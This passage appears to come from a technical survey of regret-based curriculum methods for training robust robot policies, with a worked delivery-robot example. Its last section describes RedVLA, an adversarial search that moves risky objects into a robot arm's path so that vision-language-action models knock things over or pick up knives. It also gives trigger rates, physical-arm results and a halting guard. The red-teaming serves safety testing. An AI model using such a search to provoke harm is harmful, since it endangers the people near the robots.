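The always-successful policy has a regret below C in every scenario. In a solvable scenario it succeeds, and the returns of successes differ by less than C. In an unsolvable one every policy fails, and the returns of failures also differ by less than C. The minimax-regret policy's worst-case regret can be no higher, so it is also below C. Because failing in a solvable scenario gives a regret of at least C, the minimax-regret policy must succeed in every solvable scenario.

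The delivery robot may or may not meet these conditions, depending on how success is defined. If success means delivering the drink without a collision, the lowest return for a success in the table is 8 and the highest for a failure is 0, so C is 8. But returns for failures range from 0 to −100, which breaks the third condition. If success means only avoiding a collision, harmless runs return 0 to 10 and collisions return −90 to −100. C is then 90, returns within each group vary by only 10, and the guarantee applies. Standing still also counts as success under this definition, but going slowly has lower worst-case regret.

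Realistic penalties may violate the conditions again. If a bump returns −20 and a scald returns −1,000, failures differ by 980 points, while C is only 20. The minimax-regret policy might then allow an avoidable bump in one scenario to reduce the harm from an unavoidable scald in another.

Dennis and colleagues use small examples to show that other rules can fail even when the conditions hold. Suppose policy A returns 0 in two scenarios, while policy B returns 100 in one and −1 in the other. A rule that maximizes the worst-case return chooses A, which never succeeds, because its worst return is one point higher than B's.

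In their second example, no fixed training distribution makes a reliable policy the best on average. That policy returns 75 in each of five scenarios, which counts as success. Five other policies each return 100 in four scenarios and 0 in the fifth, each failing in a different scenario. If all scenarios are equally common, the reliable policy averages 75 and the others 80. Changing q shifts the others' individual averages, but the mean of those averages stays at 80, so at least one policy always beats 75. Minimax regret chooses the reliable policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

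### PAIRED

Nobody knows the best possible return in most scenarios, so the designer needs something else to compare the policy with. Dennis and colleagues use a second policy, the antagonist, which trains in the same scenarios. Their algorithm, PAIRED, repeats these steps:

1. The designer chooses the parameters of a scenario.
2. Both policies run in it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the first policy's average return.
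4. It updates the first policy to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and the designer to raise it.

Suppose the antagonist's returns at a blind corner are 8, −100 and 8, and the returns of the robot's policy are −100, −100 and 8. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return, 8, minus the robot's average return, −64, which is 72.

If neither policy can succeed, they do about equally badly and the designer gains little. If the reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the antagonist earns more in easier scenarios. The designer therefore gains most from the easiest scenario that the first policy still fails. Once the first policy learns to handle that scenario, the designer has to find a harder one, so the scenarios form a curriculum without anyone defining difficulty.

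The main experiments used mazes on a 13 × 13 grid in which the designer placed the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks. The policy saw only a 5 × 5 area around it. Dennis and colleagues then tested the policies on layouts designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five trained policies:

| Training scenarios | Solved the labyrinth | Solved the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen to minimise return | 10% | 0% |
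| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED was clearly better, although 18% is only nine successes out of 50. The designer that minimised return could wall off the goal, which taught the policy nothing.

In a second experiment, the designer applied extra torque to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper, up to a limit that rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 training rounds. Once the limit reached 100%, the return-minimising designer drove the hopper's return to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED kept the task possible, and its policy performed better when the hopper's mass and friction changed.

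PAIRED can stall if most of the designer's early scenarios are impossible. When the designer had to build mazes square by square, the paths that the policy learned to solve averaged about 2 squares, compared with 15 in the usual set-up. Dennis and colleagues suspect that random choices in this format usually produced impossible mazes. Both policies then failed, and the designer got no signal about how to improve.

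The antagonist can also miss the hazards that matter most. If both policies take the blind corner at full speed and hit the person, the estimated regret is zero, but the true regret is 108. Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three learners reach an equilibrium, the first policy does at least as well as the antagonist in every scenario. However, if the antagonist is reckless, the first policy can meet that standard and still be reckless.

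### Prioritised level replay

The environment-design literature calls a scenario a level, which gives prioritised level replay its name. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, don't train a designer at all. Their algorithm draws scenarios at random and returns to the most useful ones:

1. Decide at random whether to draw a new scenario or replay an old one.
2. Run the policy in it and use the run for training.
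3. Score the scenario by how far the policy's predictions of its return were from what it received, and record when the scenario was last used.

To pick a scenario i for replay, the algorithm mixes two probabilities:

P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(i) + ρ × P_age(i).

P_score(i) is proportional to (1/rank of i)^(1/β), where the highest-scoring scenario has rank 1. P_age(i) is proportional to the number of runs since the algorithm last used scenario i. In the main experiments, β and ρ, the weight on P_age, were both 0.1. This makes the exponent 10, so the second-ranked scenario has about a thousandth of the top one's weight. The top scenario therefore gets about 90% of all replays until its score falls, and nearly all replays of the other scenarios come from the age term. The age term also refreshes old scores, which describe an earlier version of the policy. The method brought no gain without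 the age term or with age alone.

The researchers tested the method on 16 video games, with 200 training levels for each. On new levels, returns were 28% higher on average than with random sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the games.

The score above measures surprise, which isn't the same as regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced it with estimates of regret and made one more change, which gives the robust version:

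1. Decide at random whether to explore or replay.
2. To explore, draw a random scenario, run the policy and estimate its regret. Store the scenario if its regret is among the highest so far, but don't train on the run.
3. To replay, pick a scenario from the store, train on it and update its estimate.

It seems wasteful to throw away half of the training data, but the random scenarios pull the policy towards doing well on average, at the expense of the worst case. If a share 1 − p of training runs use random scenarios, the worst-case regret at equilibrium may exceed the minimum by up to

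2 × (B⁺ − B⁻) × (1 − p),

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. The delivery robot's returns span 110 points. With half of the training runs random, the excess could be 110, which is as large as regret can get, so the guarantee is empty. With a tenth random, it is at most 22.

The robust version also significantly outperformed the original in a car-racing game, although it trained on half as much data. Policies trained on random curves and then drove replicas of 20 Formula One tracks. In mazes, both versions beat PAIRED with less than a twelfth of its training steps.

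PAIRED did badly in the racing game because its designer found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. These tracks became simpler over time, and the first policy drove poorly even on easy ones. Adding replay helped, but the result was still worse than training on random tracks. Estimating regret from an antagonist's performance can therefore give worse training than choosing scenarios at random.

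### ACCEL

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) contrasts PAIRED, which generates scenarios, with level replay, which selects them. ACCEL does some of both by editing scenarios that already have high regret. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced the method, which adds these steps to robust replay:

1. Start with simple scenarios.
2. After training on a stored scenario, make small changes to produce new ones.
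3. Run the policy in the new scenarios without training on them, and estimate its regret.
4. Store those with high regret, so that later rounds can train on them and edit them again.

At the blind corner, ACCEL might start with a person standing still 3 m away, then make the person walk, shorten the gap and lower the floor's friction. ACCEL can reach the right combination in steps, as long as each scenario along the way has enough regret to stay in the store, whereas random sampling would have to draw the whole combination at once.

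The robotics test used BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot crossing ground with stumps, pits, stairs and rough patches. Eight parameters set the terrain, and ACCEL changed one at a time, according to *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* tested the policies on an easy course, a hard course and four courses that each isolated one kind of obstacle. The other methods struggled, probably because much of the parameter space was not useful for learning. POET, an earlier method, trains a population of walkers and courses. ACCEL solved terrain of about the same difficulty in 2.07 billion simulation steps, less than 0.5% of the number POET used.

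Random draws and random edits may find too few useful scenarios in a large simulator. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* with mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the robot can walk around the door, and only a few require the key. The step-out has the same problem, because a small change in timing can turn a collision into an uneventful run.

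DEGen trains a designer that builds each maze while the policy explores it, adding only the parts that come into view. This makes it easier to tell which of the designer's choices led to high regret. With a new way of estimating regret, DEGen matched or beat replay in small mazes and did much better in large ones.

### Why training may miss the equilibrium

None of these guarantees ensures that training will reach an equilibrium, as Dennis and colleagues and the paper on robust replay both acknowledge. The policy and the designer can instead keep changing in response to each other, as in the corridor example for RARL, and maximising regret doesn't prevent this.

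In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium. The original proof treats the game as a payoff table with a finite number of policies. In practice, both sides are neural networks that change by small steps, and either can get stuck at a point that is best only among its immediate neighbours. The theorem behind the original guarantee doesn't cover such games.

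Monette and colleagues simplify the designer's job. It gets a fixed list of scenarios and learns only the share y of training runs that each should have. The game becomes

min_π max_y Σ yᵢ × Regret(π, θᵢ) + α × H(y),

where H(y) is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal, and α sets how much this evenness counts. For a given policy, the best shares are proportional to exp(Regret/α). If the robot goes slowly, its regrets in the three scenarios are 2, 0 and 5. With α = 2, the designer would choose the open corridor in 17% of runs, the step-out in 6% and the unavoidable impact in 77%. These shares change smoothly with the policy, so the designer doesn't jump from one scenario to another.

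Monette and colleagues prove that training converges if the designer also learns much faster than the policy. It converges only to a point where neither side can gain by a small change, and a much better policy may exist further away. For a practical version of the method, they dropped some of the proof's assumptions because these made the results worse. This version beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks.

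### Rare scenarios and missing harms

Even at equilibrium, minimax regret accounts for harm only to the extent that the reward penalizes it. Suppose the reward subtracts only 3 points for a collision, so that a fast run with a collision returns 7. Leaving out the unavoidable impact, the largest regret is now 1 for going fast and 2 for going slowly, so the minimax-regret choice is to go fast. If the reward doesn't penalize spilling coffee on passers-by, a scenario in which somebody is scalded may have no regret, which would give the designer no reason to choose it. Choosing scenarios by regret therefore requires a well-chosen collision penalty as much as oversampling does.

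Like RARL's objective, regret ignores how likely a scenario is. Suppose only the open corridor and the step-out can occur. Going fast then has the higher average return unless people step out in more than 1.8% of runs, but minimax regret favours going slowly however rare the step-out is. So the builder again has to keep absurd hazards out of the parameter ranges.

When p is a guess, ignoring it can be an advantage. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary training can overlook rare scenarios. In its example, a simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, because the two goals rarely conflict in training.

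Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops when the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. If the goals conflict in no more than a share ε of scenarios, a policy can fail in all the conflicting scenarios and still meet this condition. A delivery robot that meets step-outs in 1 run in 1,000 could ignore them and still be within 0.1% of the best average. A policy within ε of the minimax regret can't neglect rare scenarios this way. If it ignores the cheese, the designer can move the cheese away from the corner, and the policy's regret in that scenario will exceed ε.

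In grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust to this problem than random sampling, though it didn't always prevent it. The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare scenarios, which is a strong assumption for hazards that nobody has thought about. It also assumes that the policy can observe which scenario it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give policies that can't a weaker bound that allows for the regret no single policy can avoid.

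### Regret that no policy can remove

The table assumes that the robot picks one speed for all three scenarios, as it might have to if it couldn't tell them apart in advance. Each regret is how much worse that speed does than the best policy for that scenario, which can act as if the robot knew what was coming. No single speed is best in every scenario, so some regret will remain however long the robot trains.

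The designer may then choose the wrong scenarios. If the robot can choose among the three speeds at random, the game has an equilibrium in which the robot goes slowly in 77% of runs and stands still in the rest. The designer shows the open corridor in 38% of runs and the unavoidable impact in 62%. It never shows the step-out, the only scenario in which the robot's choice decides whether somebody gets hurt, because the robot's regret there is only 1.8, compared with 3.8 in the other two.

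Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem regret stagnation. In one of their examples, the robot reaches a junction with the goal hidden on one side. It gets 1 point for choosing the correct side and −1 for choosing the wrong one, so guessing averages 0 and always leaves a regret of 1. Ordinary mazes are worth at most 0.9 points, so their regret is always lower. The designer therefore keeps choosing junctions, where the robot has nothing left to learn, over mazes the robot could learn to solve.

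Their refinement plays the game in rounds:

1. Train the policy and the designer to an equilibrium, and note which scenarios the designer uses.
2. Freeze the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations that it can meet in those scenarios.
3. Remove those scenarios and play again with the rest, changing the policy only where its behaviour isn't frozen.
4. Repeat until the designer has used every scenario.

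Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the largest regret among the remaining scenarios. They call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy.

A later round could teach the delivery robot to brake once a person comes into view, provided that what the robot sees then differs from anything in the earlier scenarios. But the approach to the corner looks the same whether or not somebody is about to step out, so if the first round fixes an approach speed that leaves too little room to stop, later rounds cannot change it.

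A practical version, ReMiDi, runs a small number of rounds of fixed length, because waiting for a true equilibrium could take forever. Beukman and colleagues tested it on simulated walking robots. In some scenarios the robot had to walk despite disturbances to its actions, and in others it had to guess a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. Robust level replay trained mostly on the guessing. When the robots then had to walk without disturbances, these were the average returns:

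| Robot | Robust level replay | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

These are large differences, but Beukman and colleagues deliberately included scenarios with regret that no policy could remove. They note that such regret has seldom been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well in every scenario and practical estimates of regret are imperfect. It seems more likely to affect robots that work around blind corners, where the hazard is hidden. ReMiDi also has to determine whether a sequence of observations could have occurred in an earlier scenario. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their simulations, but it would be much harder with camera images of a busy corridor.

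SAMPLR, which Jiang and colleagues developed to correct the odds of hidden hazards such as black ice, doesn't solve the problem either. It assumes that the training distribution includes every scenario that can occur under p, and a regret-maximising designer may drop some. A simpler precaution is to reserve a share of training runs for scenarios drawn at random from the parameter ranges. This weakens the worst-case guarantee, and results in the racing experiments were better without such runs. But Monette and colleagues report that replay methods tend to work best when the policy trains on some random scenarios.

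## Estimating regret, and the evidence on robots

PAIRED estimates regret using a second policy, but replay methods, including ACCEL, usually estimate it from the runs of the policy being trained. If the estimate is poor, the robot trains on the wrong hazards.

### Two common scores

Both standard scores use a value network, which most reinforcement-learning algorithms train alongside the policy anyway. It takes what the robot senses at step t, oₜ, and predicts the return still to come, V(oₜ). With reward r and discount γ, the error of one prediction is

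δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ).

In their work on robust replay, Jiang and colleagues proposed positive value loss (PVL) for a run of T steps:

PVL = (1/T) × Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. Their other score, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), uses R_max, the highest return the policy has ever had in the scenario:

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ)).

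If all the reward arrives at the end and γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum in PVL is the run's return minus the prediction. PVL then measures how far runs exceed the prediction, counting those that fall short as zero. The table below applies both scores to the delivery robot, assuming the prediction stays the same throughout each run.

| Scenario | Returns | Prediction | PVL | MaxMC | True regret |
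|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps out; the robot hits them half the time, but could always avoid them | 8 or −100 | −46 | 27 | 54 | 54 |
| Somebody runs at the robot and, whatever it does, swerves away half the time | 10 or −100 | −45 | 27.5 | 55 | 0 |
| A person steps out; the robot always hits them, but could always avoid them | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 108 |
| The robot always passes safely, but the prediction is too low | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

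MaxMC estimates regret exactly in the first row. Both scores are almost unchanged in the second row, although the outcome there is pure luck and no policy could improve it. The robot could learn the most from the third row, but that row scores zero because the policy has never achieved a better return there. In the last row, only the prediction is wrong.

An unsolvable scenario that always ends the same way also scores zero once the predictions are accurate. That score is correct, but we can't use it to tell this scenario from the case in the third row.

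### Which scenarios the scores select

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked what these scores select in practice. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot must reach a goal across an 11 m square map using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 maps on which the success rates of a policy trained by level replay were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and compared each map's score with the policy's success rate on it.

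Rutherford and colleagues report in their abstract that the usual scores correlate with success rate and not with regret. In their detailed results, however, MaxMC correlates only slightly with success rate. PVL was weakly related to how much the policy could learn from a map, but it varied so much that it often gave high scores to maps the policy had already mastered. They suspect that the value network predicts poorly when the robot sees only part of the map, which is the problem in the last row of the table above.

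The maps that each method stored for training are stronger evidence. These are averages over the course of training, from three runs per method, where p is the success rate on a map (not the nominal distribution):

| Source of the maps | Success rate | Average p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69% | 0.01 |
| Level replay with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| Level replay with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
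| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selected by p(1 − p) | 59% | 0.22 |

Some of the rise from 69% is desirable, since it comes from leaving out impossible maps. But the policy could already solve most of the stored maps.

The last row is Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability. It regularly tests the current policy on thousands of random maps, ranks them by p(1 − p), and trains on the highest-ranked maps. They reason that p is the chance of a successful run to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so the product estimates the expected gain.

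To test robustness, they drew 10,000 solvable maps and ran each policy ten times on each. They then reran each policy on the maps where it had done worst, so that bad luck in the first ten runs wouldn't count against it. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over the whole set, but the new method did better on the worst maps, as it did in two kinds of grid maze. The extra test runs took little time on a graphics card, so JaxNav training took 46 minutes, compared with 84 for robust replay.

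Regret itself worked well as a criterion for ranking maps. When Rutherford and colleagues gave the algorithm only solvable maps and ranked them by failure rate (1 − p), which is close to true regret on such maps, it performed as well as their own method. The same ranking did poorly when impossible maps were included, because they have a failure rate of 100% and so rank highest.

### Hazards the policy almost always avoids

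For a dangerous failure, let p be the share of runs in which the policy avoids it.

| Success rate p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 |

A hazard that the policy avoids 99.9% of the time scores 250 times lower than one it avoids half the time. In JaxNav, the method trained only on the 100 highest-scoring maps out of every 5,000 random ones, so a hazard like this would almost never be selected. Its score may even be zero, since the policy has a 99% chance of not failing in ten tries.

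Whether that matters depends on how often the robot meets the hazard and how badly someone could be hurt, and p(1 − p) includes neither. If the hazard occurs once in 1,000 deliveries, the robot has one collision per million deliveries. If it occurs on every delivery, the robot has one per thousand, ten times its original rate. The policy could also get worse at this hazard for some time before the score rose enough to bring the hazard back into training.

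Moving the peak of the score doesn't solve this. Rutherford and colleagues tried peaks at several success rates in JaxNav, and 0.6 worked best. A peak at 0.99 gave poor results, presumably because the robot spent its training on maps from which it had little left to learn.

True regret has a similar problem if the collision penalty is small. With returns of 8 and −100, failing once in 1,000 runs gives a regret of only 0.11, whereas going slowly in an open corridor gives 2. A collision would have to lose the robot about 2,000 points for this hazard to produce as much regret as the slow delivery.

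Monette and colleagues replace p(1 − p) with the variance of the returns, which takes the size of the penalty into account. The nearly mastered hazard then scores 0.001 × 108², or about 12. A delivery worth 10 points that fails harmlessly half the time scores 0.25 × 10², or 25. The collision now has almost half the priority of the delivery problem, instead of 1/250. However, the score is meant for deterministic simulators, where luck doesn't affect the result. The scenario with the person who swerves away half the time would score 3,025 and dominate training.

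Monette and colleagues' proof that training converges covers regret but not this score, so their practical method gives up the guarantee.

### Newer scores

Hard scenarios tend to go worse than predicted, and PVL discards exactly those runs. Mead and colleagues therefore proposed Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which measures how far a run fell below the best outcome that the value network predicted along the way. In simplified form, without discounting, the score is

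max over t of (reward so far + V(oₜ)) − the run's final return.

Suppose the network predicts a return of −1 as the robot approaches the corner and 6 when the way looks clear. The robot then hits somebody, and the actual return is −100. PVL is zero, but the new score is 106. The full version of the score averages over different starting points and look-ahead lengths.

An overoptimistic prediction can give an unsolvable scenario a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero wherever the policy has never succeeded. This removes the impossible scenarios, but it also removes those in which the robot always hits a person it could have avoided. Luck also remains a problem, because for the person who swerves away half the time, the simplified score averages 27.5, the same as PVL.

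Mead and colleagues compared the scores in mazes, with eight training runs per method. MNA improved both level replay and ACCEL. In mazes that required a key, level replay with MNA was the best of the existing methods, while Sampling for Learnability did poorly. They suggest that looking only at the final outcome may not be enough in such tasks. Their maze designer, DEGen, did better still, but took about four times as long to train as replay.

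Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, do without an estimate of regret. Their method runs the policy in a scenario, makes a trial update to its parameters φ, and measures how far they moved:

score = (1/α) × ‖φ_new − φ_old‖²,

where α is the step size. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. For a small update, the improvement in the training objective J is roughly the gradient ∇J times the change in the parameters.
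2. If the update follows the gradient, the change is α∇J, so ∇J equals the change divided by α.
3. The improvement is therefore roughly the squared change divided by α.

The method discards the trial update after scoring the scenario. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation is idealised. One difficulty is that an update based on a few runs also contains noise, which increases its squared length. If a person sometimes swerves away by luck, the robot's parameters may move a lot after each run even though the updates cancel out on average.

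In unfamiliar mazes, the middle half of PACE's results averaged 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the best competing method. The average shortfall from the target score was 0.172, compared with 0.299. If a perfect result counts as 1 in both measures, the worst quarter of PACE's results must have averaged only about 0.4. PACE still did better overall than its competitors, but the worst quarter matters most for safety. PACE also beat the other methods in Craftax, a grid-based survival game.

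### Generating scenarios with a diffusion model

All of these scores rank scenarios that the simulator has already run. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, use estimated regret to generate new ones. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample through many small corrections. Their method, ADD, works as follows:

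1. Train a diffusion model on random scenarios, before the policy starts to learn.
2. Train a second network, the critic, to predict the range of returns that the current policy would get in any scenario θ.
3. Estimate regret as the average of the best predicted returns minus the average of all of them.
4. While the diffusion model is producing a scenario, push each correction in the direction that raises this estimate.
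5. Train the policy on the resulting scenarios, update the critic, and go back to step 3.

The critic supplies the slope for step 4, so the simulator doesn't need to provide it. The method aims to generate each scenario with probability proportional to exp(ω × Regret), so a larger ω concentrates training on the worst cases. Monette and colleagues later based their regularised game on the same idea.

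Chung and colleagues trained five policies per method and tested them on 12 mazes designed by people. ADD's policies solved 85% on average, compared with 72% for ACCEL and 63% for the same diffusion model without guidance. Part of ADD's lead over ACCEL comes from measuring training in simulation steps, many of which ACCEL uses to score scenarios. When ADD had only half as many steps, so that both methods made the same number of policy updates, the two tied.

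ADD also had the highest return on all six courses for a simulated two-legged walker, averaging 149.6. With half the training steps it averaged 127.4, which still beat robust replay. The random courses were too hard for the walker at first, so ADD produced easier ones.

The regret estimate still depends on the spread of the policy's own returns. With an accurate critic, it would be high for a person who might swerve away by luck and zero for a person the robot always hits. Chung and colleagues say they have no tight bound on the error, and that the critic always lags slightly behind the policy.

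According to *TRACED* (2025), a method called CENIE favours scenarios that lead to unfamiliar situations, in addition to using regret. That could let the robot practise a hazard whose regret it has underestimated, as long as the hazard looks different from what it has already seen.

### Rare scenarios and unintended goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether regret-based training finds the rare scenarios in which the intended goal, such as reaching the cheese, conflicts with an unintended one, such as going to the corner. They call these scenarios distinguishing levels.

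Their theory also quantifies the loss. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share b of the scenarios that the policy encounters in use, and pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than C points in each. If such levels are too rare in training, ordinary training can produce a policy that loses more than b × C points on average in use. Under the assumptions already described, a policy within ε of the minimax regret loses at most ε, whatever b is.

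In three grid worlds, the researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the first world, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the tests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake wasted time gathering them.

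With random sampling, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the first and third worlds unless about 10% of training scenarios were distinguishing ones. In the second world, 1% was enough. Regret-based methods usually showed the mouse these scenarios much more often than they occurred in the random draws. In the corner world, the mouse learned the right goal with every regret-based method when distinguishing scenarios made up 1% of the random draws, and with some methods when they made up less.

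The exception was the keys world, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used the highest return seen so far as its estimate of the best possible return. In the distinguishing levels, the mouse rarely got a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low and ACCEL concentrated on the wrong scenarios. This is a milder form of the error in the delivery robot's third row.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best return exactly, ACCEL did well in all three worlds at every share above zero. An algorithm can do this calculation for a small maze, but not for a robot in a busy corridor, so whether the theory helps robots at all may depend on how good the estimate is.

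The search must also be able to reach the hazard. Level replay can only repeat scenarios it has already drawn. In the main tests, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary scenario into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could learn the right goal even if the random draws contained no distinguishing scenarios. So for the delivery robot, the edits should be able to add a person to an empty corridor as well as move one already there.

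### From simulated mazes to physical robots

Most of the evidence for regret-based training comes from grid mazes and games with few kinds of action and trivial physics. The tests on simulated bodies use walkers, hoppers and similar machines, and measure return, which mostly reflects how well the machine moves. The driving evidence comes largely from a racing game with no pedestrians. These results support the claim that choosing scenarios by regret can make a policy more robust, at least in simulation, but they provide almost no evidence about caution around people.

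JaxNav is the closest to a working robot. Its robot is half a metre wide, takes time to speed up and slow down, and moves at up to 1 m/s. The gaps between obstacles are about as tight as in the BARN Challenge, an annual competition for real navigation robots. One version has four robots that must avoid each other, and Sampling for Learnability did best there too. But the simulation has no people in it, and Rutherford and colleagues report success rates but not how often or how hard the robots hit something.

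None of these studies of regret reports a test on a physical robot. Rutherford and colleagues argue that JaxNav policies should transfer to hardware, because another team successfully moved a navigation policy from a similarly detailed simulator to real robots. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that selecting scenarios by regret or p(1 − p) would improve a real robot's performance. The ANYbotics comparison with prioritised level replay, described earlier, also took place in simulation.

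The studies also compute regret from the task reward, not from a separate measure of harm. In JaxNav, reaching the goal adds 4 points, a collision subtracts 4, and each step within 40 cm of an obstacle subtracts 0.1. These values may work for walls but are arbitrary for people, and they determine which scenarios have high regret.

A builder could instead calculate regret on harm alone. If H(π, θ) is the expected harm when policy π runs in scenario θ, the avoidable part is

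H(π, θ) − min_π′ H(π′, θ).

An unavoidable collision would score zero, and one that a slower robot would have avoided would score highly even if the robot still delivered the drink. But a robot that never moved would rarely do avoidable harm, so the builder would still have to require both the policy and the policies it is compared with to make deliveries.

The lowest possible harm, like the highest possible return, is usually unknown. It may be easier to estimate, though, because one harmless delivery by a slow, hand-written controller can show that the robot could have avoided the collision. The controller would have to rely on the robot's own sensors, and it would need several runs in any scenario where chance affects the outcome.

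## Applying the loop to robots that follow language

Most of the regret experiments used reinforcement learning to train small networks from scratch in fast simulators. A robot that follows ordinary language usually uses a VLA, and its simulated runs are much slower because the simulator has to render camera images and a network with billions of parameters has to process them before each chunk of motion. A search that needs 100,000 runs may be practical for a walking controller but require a great deal of computation for a VLA.

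A VLA also learns mainly by imitation. Reinforcement learning can directly use a run in which the delivery robot hits somebody, but imitation needs an example of what the robot should have done, and the failed run doesn't contain one. The builder must either supply the example or add a reward. Either way, too much training on a few hazards can overwrite skills that the policy learned from thousands of hours of demonstrations.

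The instruction is also part of the scenario. A robot told to "bring the coffee, she's in a hurry" might take the corner faster than one told to "bring the coffee", even if nothing else differs. A search could vary the wording as well as the scene, but each new wording must still ask for the same thing. If the search changes "put the knife away" to "hand me the knife", the robot's new behaviour isn't a failure at the original task. The searches described below vary only the scene.

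### Moving a hazard into the arm's path

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, look for scenes in which a VLA does harm while following a harmless instruction. They write the problem as a search over the starting state s and the instruction l:

max over s, l of E[safety cost], subject to E[task reward] ≥ δ,

where δ is the lowest reward that counts as success. In practice they keep the instruction fixed and add one risky object to a simulated scene:

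1. Record the gripper's path in ordinary runs, and mark where it travels, where it closes, and where it shakes back and forth.
2. Name an unsafe event and put an object that could cause it in one of those places. Check that the event can happen with a stand-in VLA and that the task is still possible.
3. Run the policy. If the event doesn't occur, find the point x\* where the gripper came closest to the object (or, for events that involve grasping, where it closed nearest to the object).
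4. Move the object from its position p towards that point, and go back to step 3:

p_new = p + α × (x\* − p) / ‖x\* − p‖.

The step α is 1 cm, and the algorithm halves it if the move would make objects overlap. The search stops when the event occurs or after ten moves, so the object never shifts by more than about 10 cm. The search needs so few runs because the arm's path in each run shows which way to move the object.

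The tests used the LIBERO tabletop tasks. Unsafe events included damaging an object or misusing a dangerous one. Some events counted as unsafe immediately, others only after enough repetitions, and others only if one thing happened before another.

| Model | Unsafe event triggered | Task success in the same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 39.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 44.7% |
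| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 45.3% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 54.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 62.1% |

These figures measure harm, but not how often the robots would cause it in use, because the search puts the object where the arm is about to go. A search also seems to count as successful if any of its attempts triggers the event. When Zhang and colleagues reran each finished scene on the model it was built for, a single run triggered the event only 46% to 71% of the time, and 59% for π0.5.

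More capable models had more unsafe events. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary runs and OpenVLA in 76.5%, but OpenVLA has the lower rate of unsafe events in the table. This is probably because a policy has to reach a hazard before it can do anything dangerous with it. OpenVLA's low rate is therefore poor evidence of caution, as was GR00T's lack of collisions in Kim's experiments.

The requirement that the task stay feasible is looser than the formula suggests. In one group of scenes, all six models failed every time because they went for the added object instead of the one they were told to handle. Zhang and colleagues still count these scenes as feasible, on the grounds that moving one object leaves a safe way to do the task. That is the right test for training scenarios, although demonstrating the safe way would be better proof.

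The attack was also tested on real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. The arms had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and they normally succeeded more than 90% of the time. With a knife lying on the target object or cups standing in the way, the arms picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of runs, with ten runs per task. Nobody was near the knife, but its presence evidently didn't make the policy stop the arm.

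### A guard that stops the robot

Zhang and colleagues used the failures they found to train a guard, without changing the policy. The guard is a small recurrent network that computes a risk score from π0's internal features at every step. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot halts. The training data included unsafe runs, safe runs with the risky object present, and ordinary safe runs, so the guard couldn't do well simply by recognising the object.

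| | Tasks used in training | Two new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe events without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Unsafe events with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success in ordinary scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

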